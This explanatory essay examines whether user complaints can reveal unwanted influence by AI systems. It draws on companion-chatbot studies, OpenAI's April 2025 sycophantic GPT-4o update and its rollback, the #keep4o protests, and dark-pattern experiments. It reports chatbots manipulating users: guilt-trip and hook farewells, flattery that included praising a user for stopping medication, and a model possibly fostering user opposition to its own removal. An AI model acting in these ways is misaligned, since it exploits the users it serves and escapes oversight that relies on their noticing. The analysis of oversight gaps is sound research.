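# User irritation and complaints as a signal of unwanted AI influence

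## What is user friction, and how could it act as oversight?

User friction is the displeasure people show towards a product through complaints, thumbs-down ratings, corrections, angry replies or cancelled subscriptions. Companies mostly use it to find faults. With AI systems, it might also reveal when a system pushes people in a direction they would reject. A chatbot, a writing assistant or a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees) can change what its users think and do, and usually only the user is there to see it happen. If some users get annoyed and say so, the developer learns something its own tests may have missed.

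How much a developer learns from user friction depends on how the attempt to influence users feels to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered some with a plea, "Please don't leave, I need you!", and others with a hook, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Both kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did, with the plea drawing an average of 0.93 further messages and the hook 3.60. Among people who kept chatting, 20.8% reacted negatively to the plea and 4.1% to the hook. These percentages come from about 50 coded conversations per version, so they represent roughly ten people annoyed by the plea and two by the hook. A developer who relied on complaints alone would probably drop the plea and keep the hook, even though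 the hook had the stronger effect.

### Why "unwanted" cannot mean "complained about"

Influence here means any change a system causes in what a person believes, wants or does. Steering is influence in a consistent direction. A chatbot that changes its users' views on a policy influences all of them, but it steers them only if it moves most of them the same way. A lot of influence is harmless, and some of it is the reason people use the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news recommender that keeps readers informed by updating their beliefs.

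Influence is unwanted when the person would object to it if they understood it and had time to think. This definition is awkward to apply because those conditions rarely hold. Still, unwanted influence shouldn't be defined as whatever people complain about, even though that would be far more convenient, because a developer could then get rid of it by hiding it better.

The convenient definition also fails because people complain when they lose an influence they like. The companion app Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares users' posts from about a month before and a month after the change. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 4 points around an unrelated update. These users were protesting the loss of something that had a strong hold on them, but the volume of protest doesn't show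 whether they would have endorsed that hold on reflection.

Manipulation is a narrower idea. It is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons the person can weigh. This definition takes a side in a dispute because it doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative. One way to rescue the account is to require only that the intent be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, similarly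 distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user around. For example, a shopper can see that a chatbot is recommending a particular laptop without knowing that the chatbot's operator earns more on it.

Friction depends heavily on whether people notice the influence. A guilt trip annoys them as it happens, but they can't be annoyed at an aim that is hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They point out that people cannot consent to influence they do not know about and may fail to resist it. Complaining is one form of resistance, so people may also fail to complain. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) goes further and describes the most dangerous and effective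 manipulation as the kind whose target does not fully realise how or why their judgment is shifting. This is a premise of the paper, not a finding, but the two farewell messages are consistent with it.

Asking people whether they noticed does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues observe that people may be wrong about how a system operates, and that the question itself can prompt a yes because survey respondents tend to agree with what the interviewer suggests.

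Covert influence is not always unwanted, though. A nudge shifts people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or changing its price much. A standard example is changing the default on organ-donor forms. This greatly raises registrations, largely because people tend to stay with the default, and many of the people it moves might be glad of it. A dark pattern is an interface design that confuses, pressures or tricks people into choices they would not otherwise make. People can overlook either one, and the difference is whether they would object once somebody explained it to them.

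### How displeasure reaches a developer

A friction signal is any sign of user displeasure that a developer could learn from. Some channels tell the developer more than others. A thumbs-down applies to one particular response but usually comes without a reason. A support ticket gives a reason, but only some kinds of users write them. Public posts are in the user's own words, and other users can join in. A cancellation gets the company's attention because it costs money, but the cause may be unclear. Some users complain only to the chatbot, and unless someone reads the transcript, the developer just sees a longer conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that anger partly explained why people sent more messages after a manipulative goodbye, and a usage count would record those messages as engagement.

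Few people use feedback channels. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examines feedback from physicians on software that drafts their clinical notes. Of 470 physicians, 415 sent no text feedback, while one sent 151 entries. A cluster of reports about sleep medicine appeared to come from a single sleep specialist, so it was evidence of problems in sleep medicine, but not that they were worse there than in other areas. The first automatic sorting of 467 entries also marked 148 as noise, although they clearly contained safety-relevant feedback. Someone with a vague feeling about a chatbot has less reason to send feedback than a physician whose patients could be harmed.

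Developers use approval data to test or train models. This data includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and similar user judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. In testing, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns with those for the current model. In training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. No company can have people judge every response in a training run, so developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict human judgments and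 supplies the scores instead.

OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is a fair reason to use it. But the company also found that this reasoning has limits. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

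In testing, a person can investigate what caused a bad rating. In training, the rating instead pushes the model toward whatever displeases people less, even if nobody understands the complaint. The model can achieve this by no longer steering people or by steering them more agreeably, and a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases.

### The four steps

Some guidance on AI governance already treats complaints as a form of oversight. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, lists the systematic collection and review of complaints about "perceived manipulation" among its measures against manipulation, alongside human review of the system's outputs. A developer can learn about unwanted influence from a complaint only if the user notices the influence, objects to it and reports it. Someone then has to trace the report to the influence, or at least to the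 feature that caused it.

Each step loses people. If N is the number of people influenced, the usable signal is

usable reports = N × (share who notice) × (share of those who object) × (share of those who report) × (share of reports that someone traces)

An example shows how quickly this shrinks. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Noticing at 10% | Noticing at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People influenced | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
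| Notice | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Object (50%) | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Report (1%) | 500 | 50 |
| Traced to the right feature (50%) | 250 | 25 |

Suppose the same feature also attracts 5,000 unrelated complaints over the same period. If those complaints are independent, their number varies at random by about the square root of 5,000, or 71. An extra 250 complaints would be about three and a half times that variation, so a careful analyst would notice them. An extra 25 would be only about a third of it, so the analyst would notice nothing, even though the system influenced the same number of people in both cases.

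Adding users improves detection slowly. Ten times as many users file ten times as many reports, both relevant and unrelated. The random variation in the unrelated reports grows by the square root of ten, so the relevant ones stand out only about three times better. To make up for the drop in the noticing rate from 10% to 1%, the system would need a hundred times as many users.

The assumption that complaints are independent is also generous, because real complaints come in bursts, after an outage or a price rise. If the total ordinarily varied by 5%, or 250 complaints, even the figures in the left-hand column would be too small to stand out. However, the arithmetic only counts reports and ignores their contents. Someone reading the reports might notice 25 people describing the same odd behaviour in similar words, whatever the totals.

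A tenfold loss at any step reduces the total equally, but some steps are easier to fix than others. A developer can add a report button or hire more people to read tickets. Getting users to notice something is harder, and a change to the system itself can unintentionally lower the rate at which they notice.

Complaints don't show N, so estimating it takes an experiment. One option is to measure belief shift, the difference between a person's stated belief before and after an interaction, and compare it with that of a control group where there is one. Another is to compare users who get a feature with a holdout group, meaning randomly chosen users who do not get it. Without such an experiment, a developer who receives few complaints cannot tell whether the system steers nobody or steers everybody gently.

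### Why steering might annoy people in the first place

Three older theories, none of them about AI, give grounds for expecting any signal at all. They bear on different steps.

Persuasion knowledge helps people notice when someone is trying to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier research had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and modelled how people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with persuasion. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics plus their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain. This literacy takes time to acquire. Most adults recognise "only two left in stock" as a sales tactic. It is much less clear that they have equivalent knowledge of a chatbot, which may or may not have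 a sales target and whose tactics may be unintended side effects of training.

People may object because of reactance, the anger and resistance they feel when they sense that their freedom to choose is under pressure. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a 2015 review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, reports that people under such pressure usually feel uncomfortable, hostile and angry, and may do the forbidden thing, disparage the source of the pressure or try to make it stop. These reactions would be useful signals to a developer. But their strength depends on how important the freedom is to the person and how large the threat seems, so a large threat that seems small should provoke very little reaction.

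The review also describes work by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons in which people reacted against a restriction that might not come into effect, but rationalised it when it was certain to. Users who see no way around a system may likewise talk themselves into being content with it, which should worry anyone who relies on complaints.

Reactance is also an imperfect signal of unwanted influence. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception and reluctance to change as two other motives for resisting a message. Reluctance to change can make people push back against influence they would welcome on reflection, such as good health advice.

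The classic account of reporting is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Exit puts pressure on a company but doesn't show it what to fix, while voice can explain the problem but takes effort from the customer. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models voice as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and tests the model on tweets to large US airlines. In the model, customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have fewer rivals to turn to. This seems to conflict with the finding about rationalised restrictions, which suggests that people with no alternative stop complaining. Which effect is stronger for a dominant AI product presumably depends on whether its users believe a complaint could change anything.

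### A safeguard now fading, or mostly noise

One of two opposed expectations is that friction has been a real safeguard and is now weakening. On this view, crude steering irritated people, the irritation reached developers, and developers learned things from it that they could not have learned otherwise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a version of this case in its title, and compares responses that a model revised using a user's feedback with responses it revised from the conversation alone. This supports the expectation only in part, because a flaw in an answer is easier to spot than a slow change in one's own opinions. Newer systems are more pleasant, and they can persuade. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on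 influence. If systems influence more people while fewer notice or mind, complaints will fall as the problem grows.

Under the other expectation, complaints were never much of a safeguard, so there is little to lose. People complain about bugs, slow responses, prices and refusals, where the chatbot declines to do what they asked. Very few complain that a system has been changing their mind, because very few ever thought it was. The noticing rate was always close to the values in the right-hand column of the table, so a developer who treats complaint handling as a check on influence is monitoring the wrong signal.

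These expectations differ about the past as well as the future, so they can be tested against past cases. If friction was a safeguard, there should be cases in which complaints exposed steering the developer had missed, and in studies of older, cruder designs, a good share of people should have noticed the steering and minded it. If friction was noise, such cases should be rare, and most should involve influence so blatant that the developer could have found it without complaints.

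## When have complaints exposed unwanted AI influence?

The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. User ratings probably helped make the model more sycophantic, and public complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and new uses of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

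Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They give a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Neither account describes a training run without the ratings, so they don't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

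OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions before release, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, its usual trial of candidate models on a small number of users. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

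The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and said it felt off, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

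So the company had a warning before the public complained, but it trusted the favourable numbers more. It could also have tested for sycophancy, as its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Better testing could have caught the same fault, so the episode is weaker evidence for complaints as a safeguard than it first appears.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had improved the model's personality, but he conceded that it still "glazes too much", as The Decoder (2025) reported. (To glaze is slang for flattering someone excessively.)

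Users soon posted screenshots. One user had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes two more screenshots. In one, ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. In the other, it appeared to reassure a user who said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

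On Sunday, Altman called the last couple of updates "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Complaints were probably the main reason OpenAI reversed its decision over a weekend, since its earlier measurements had favoured the update. They may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI says it was also monitoring usage and internal signals. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks everyone who had "spoken up about this".

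The public hated a model that had won its A/B test. A commentator quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Averaging could also explain the result, since a test can come out positive if most users are mildly pleased and a few are furious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users". If those users were a furious minority, OpenAI sided with them against its own approval data. I think few people would now call that a mistake, but OpenAI would not have made that choice by simply counting likes and dislikes.

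Many of those who complained were not under the model's influence. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that some posts were closer to informal red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This makes complaints a more useful signal, because bystanders could reproduce the behaviour and report it on behalf of the people the system had influenced. The four-step calculation above counted only reports from the influenced people themselves.

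In March, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Their emails described a chatbot that knew them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The emails were a valuable warning, but software that sorts messages into praise and complaints would have classified them as praise.

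After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on checks more weight, offer an optional early testing phase and publish known limitations with each update. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Most of these measures are meant to find faults before general release.

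Automated monitoring can catch a problem when a company already measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The notes don't mention user complaints.

### When users defended the model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced it would retire GPT-4o again, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

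The protest lasted much longer than the one in April. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October. By then, one supporter was asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it.

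Complaints about the flattering model's removal may have been partly a product of its influence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its removal. If so, a developer who gave in to these complaints would be protecting that influence.

The users' own reasons were more varied than this. Wu used a language model to sort the posts, and 22,879 of them included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count under two headings.

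| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work; some did both. One user called it a partner in their creative business and said that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Some users, including one who wrote "The Human-AI connection is not a bug", had plainly heard criticism of such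 attachments and rejected it.

Many were also angry about how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 such posts. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai says this is consistent with reactance, the urge to resist when a choice is taken away. If that is right, part of the protest was about OpenAI's pressure on users and would have followed the forced removal of almost any tool they relied on.

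Later events support that reading. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports a similar reaction in November 2026, when fans of GPT-5.6 said its replacement was inferior. OpenAI had promised sycophancy tests long before GPT-5.6 existed, so a fondness for flattery probably doesn't explain every such protest.

None of this settles whether GPT-4o's influence on its defenders was unwanted, and the Replika protest didn't settle that question for Replika either. People can have good reasons to depend on a flattering model. For example, a freelancer who has spent a year learning a model's quirks loses the benefit of that effort when the model disappears.

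In April users complained that ChatGPT was too agreeable, but in August they complained that it was too cold. OpenAI (2026) says the August feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

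The volume of protest also did not decide the outcome. OpenAI gave way to the protest in August but went ahead with the retirement in February, around when posting peaked. It pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying users and doesn't say whether the total includes users who couldn't choose it.

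### Who reports, and what they report

Public campaigns are rare, so AI developers mostly depend on routine feedback, which is scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers using an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the participants had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totaling about 36,000 turns. They rated around 200 turns, or 0.6%, and rated at least one turn in about 2% of conversations. These were professionals using their employer's tool, so the rate for a public chatbot could be quite different.

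The same users expressed their feelings far more often in their messages than through the rating buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons. The labels matched human judgment on 85% of the negative messages that the researchers checked. Users with more negative messages in the first month were slightly less likely to return in the second (a correlation of 0.15).

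Public chatbot conversations also contain plenty of displeasure, but estimates of how much depend heavily on what researchers count. *WildFeedback* (2024) analysed 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange from WildChat, a public dataset, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8%. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by 13,582 to 5,447. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a different method on the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange and found feedback in 485. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare.

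So a developer who reads conversations may find ten or more times as much displeasure as one who counts thumbs ratings, but very little of it necessarily concerns influence. The categories of dissatisfaction in *WildFeedback* include factual errors, insufficient detail, poor style and requests for revision, all of which concern the quality of the answer. A user who received a fluent, pleasant answer that nudged them towards a conclusion would have nothing to report under any of them.

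Feedback forms have a similar bias. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined the chatbot's feedback features. They concluded that the design encouraged quick, individual comments about performance and discouraged discussion among users. Such discussion can help reveal unwanted influence, because one person's odd conversation may look like a fluke until others describe the same thing. Over three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers deliberately sought people who had given feedback, but also recruited on forums for active users and through a paid survey site, so the sample can't show exactly how people who give feedback differ from those who don't.

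Public posts are skewed in a different way, because one person can post many times. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each, so the total of 61,846 posts is a poor guide to how many people cared. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, or about four each.

Older complaint systems have the same difficulty. Drug and vaccine regulators rely partly on voluntary reports, and patients and doctors leave many side effects unreported. Dai and colleagues cite studies of existing reporting systems in which different groups reported different problems at different rates, so the sleep specialist who often wrote about AI scribes was not an isolated case.

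Complaints can reveal a harm even when few people report it. If people report one in twenty side effects for every vaccine, a vaccine with unusually many reports will still stand out. Complaints become less reliable when the reporting rate changes along with the harm, as it might when a chatbot becomes more flattering.

### Pooling the reports

Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate process called aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. In their hypothetical example, ChatGPT users submit transcripts with notes, and OpenAI restores an earlier model if the reports reveal dangerous sycophancy.

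The main example is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Staff compare how often problems are reported for each vaccine with how often they would expect them anyway. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, clinicians noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of pooled reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single doctor could have learned from their own patients.

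By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the company and requires a response. Academics have found troubling patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the database as a whole. A company can answer every complaint properly without learning that the complaints share a cause.

Sorting reports by type would make small increases easier to detect. In the invented example above, 25 relevant reports were hard to notice among 5,000 unrelated ones. Suppose users had selected the type of problem on a form, and only 100 unrelated reports fell into the same category as the 25. Random variation in those unrelated reports would be about 10, so an extra 25 would be two and a half times that variation and worth investigating.

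Pooling could also help with influence that the user doesn't notice, because the proposal allows reports from family and friends. One of its sample reports reads, "the model has been telling my partner that they are a 'chosen one'". A partner may notice a change that builds up over weeks and that the user welcomes. This works only if other people can see the change, and a partner is unlikely to report that the user's views on a tax have moved by a few points.

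The system would miss other kinds of steering too. Comparing complaints with their usual level can't reveal influence that has been there from the start, because that level already reflects it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that organised groups could flood the system with reports. They also see a trade-off in who should run it. A developer can match reports to product changes and fix the fault, but may prefer to ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside body is freer to publish, but can't change the model and may run out of money.

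### Why April's version was caught and March's was not

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too, so OpenAI had replaced one sycophantic model with another. It kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. GG then served as the default for hundreds of millions of people, without a comparable backlash.

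Users noticed HH partly because it arrived suddenly, so they could compare it with the model they had talked to earlier that week. They could make the same kind of comparison when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Wu found that #keep4o posts also rose and fell with changes to the service. HH was probably cruder than GG as well, so comparing the two can't show whether users noticed HH because it was cruder or because it arrived suddenly.

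The fault was also funny and visible in a single reply, so anyone could type in a terrible business plan, screenshot the praise and post it. Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy seemed to affect every kind of user, so each could add an example, and that likes and reposts on X roughly pooled these examples. Another habit may have been easy to spot for the same reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which resembles the farewell hooks that kept people chatting to companion apps. OpenAI didn't say in its release note whether complaints prompted the change.

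Complaints about slower harms had none of these advantages. Around the time of the April update, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so HH could not have been the whole cause. Each case was long and private, nobody could reproduce it with one prompt, and no rollback followed. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

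OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress when HH was released. After GPT-5 came out, the company analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but OpenAI could not have estimated the number from user complaints.

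## Do people notice nudges, and which designs make them angry?

When ChatGPT users complained in April 2025, nobody could say how many other people the model had influenced without annoying them. Experiments on nudges and dark patterns can measure this kind of influence, because the researchers decide what each participant sees and can compare the people a design influenced with the people it angered.

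### Defaults keep working after people hear about them

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, a 2015 paper by George Loewenstein and colleagues, describes an experiment on advance directives, in which people state the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Participants filled in a hypothetical form with a default already selected, which was the option they would get if they did nothing. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

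Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same in a 2018 laboratory experiment, *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* A default raised the amount people contributed to reducing carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, and reactance didn't seem to alter how people responded to the disclosures.

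So people can know about an influence and still go along with it. They may approve of the default or not care enough to change it. Participants in both experiments had little reason to object, because one experiment used a hypothetical form and the other a good cause. Dark patterns are a harder test, because they push people towards things many of them don't want.

### Spotting a dark pattern

Most people miss dark patterns in ordinary apps. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues examined 240 popular mobile apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. In their online experiment with 589 users, most didn't recognise the dark patterns, although people did better once they knew about the problem.

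In a 2021 survey of 406 people by Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, respondents generally knew that manipulative designs could influence them. But this awareness didn't enable them to resist, and they were often unsure what harm the designs might do to them. This is compatible with the previous result, since someone can know that apps use tricks and still overlook the one on the screen. To make a useful complaint, they have to notice that specific trick.

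A more intrusive design isn't always more effective. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment by Midas Nouwens and colleagues on requests for consent to data collection. Some requests blocked the page until the user answered and others appeared in a banner that people could ignore, but this made no difference to how many consented. Leaving the "reject all" button off the first page did raise consent, though a missing button is much easier to overlook than a blocked page.

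People can fall for manipulative designs even when they are trying to resist them. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, had people sign up for a realistic but fake video-streaming service. According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the project, more than 1,700 people took part and each made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private settings throughout. Several common designs, including preselected options and extra clicks, still led people in this half to give up private information, even though they understood the goal. Some did overcome the dark patterns, but those who failed presumably thought they had done what they were asked, so they would have seen nothing to complain about.

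### The identity-theft experiment

The best evidence on anger comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019), which measured both how well dark patterns worked and how people felt afterwards. The researchers recruited 1,963 American adults for what looked like a survey about privacy. Near the end, they told everyone that their answers showed heightened concern about privacy and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for an identity-theft protection plan. It would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan didn't exist, and the researchers told participants so after the survey.

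Participants could get out of the plan, but how easily depended on the group the researchers had randomly put them in:

- The control group saw two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".
- The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" then had to select "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" to decline. Finally, the survey asked them why, and offered mostly foolish reasons such as "My credit rating is already bad".
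- The aggressive group saw the same first two screens. Anyone still declining then had to get through three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and a trick question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan. After that came the request for a reason.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Wrote an angry comment | 5.70% | 6.09% | 12.82% |
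| Mood, from 1 (happy and relaxed) to 7 (aggravated and annoyed) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Felt free to refuse, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) | 6.21 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Interest in a follow-up study, from 1 to 7 | 4.46 | 4.11 | 3.97 |
| Left the survey during the offer | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |

These figures come from a 2019 draft. The published version, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), reaches the same conclusions about acceptance and backlash. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz's 2022 presentation for California's privacy agency, gives the same numbers for acceptance, mood and angry comments.

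For every 1,000 people, the mild design produced about 145 more acceptances than the control and four more angry comments. The difference in comments could easily be due to chance. The aggressive design produced about 306 more acceptances and 71 more angry comments. Someone reading the comments would therefore have noticed the aggressive design and missed the mild one, even though the mild one more than doubled acceptance.

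People who saw the mild design felt slightly less free to refuse and were less interested in taking part in another study, and both differences were statistically significant. Lower interest in coming back is a weak form of exit. But the researchers could detect these differences only because they used a control group and asked everyone the same questions, and a company that waits for complaints does neither.

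Because the mild and aggressive groups saw the same first two screens, the extra anger must have come from the later ones. Those screens also raised acceptance, but 141 of the 217 people in the aggressive group who accepted did so on the first screen, before they had seen a countdown or a trick question. The first screen only relabeled two buttons and preselected one of them. Across both dark-pattern groups, 20.7% of people accepted on that screen, compared with 11.3% in the control group.

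Quitting is strong evidence of displeasure, because the people who left gave up their payment, usually after spending ten minutes or more on the survey. Sixty-five people left during the aggressive version and nine during the mild one. None of them reached the comment box, so the 12.82% figure probably understates how much anger the aggressive design caused.

In another respect, the comment rates are too high to apply to real products. Everyone who finished the survey got a box asking for questions, comments or concerns, so complaining took almost no effort. The Google developers in the previous section hardly ever used the rating buttons that were in front of them all day.

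### Who got angry

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's study, the extra annoyance in the aggressive group came from people who declined the plan. They were much more aggravated than people who declined it in the other two groups. Among people who accepted the plan, mood did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The people most likely to complain about a tactic are those on whom it failed. Their complaints can still reveal that the tactic exists, but they are a poor guide to how many people it influenced or who those people were.

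Accepting ended the pressure, so most people in the aggressive group who accepted had seen only one fairly gentle screen, while those who declined had sat through all the others. Perhaps countdowns annoy everyone, and the people who gave in early avoided them. The two groups also selected themselves, and some who accepted probably wanted the plan. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that giving in makes people feel better, perhaps because they talk themselves into wanting what they have accepted. Whatever the reason, the result is much the same for a developer reading complaints, because real dark patterns also usually stop once the user complies.

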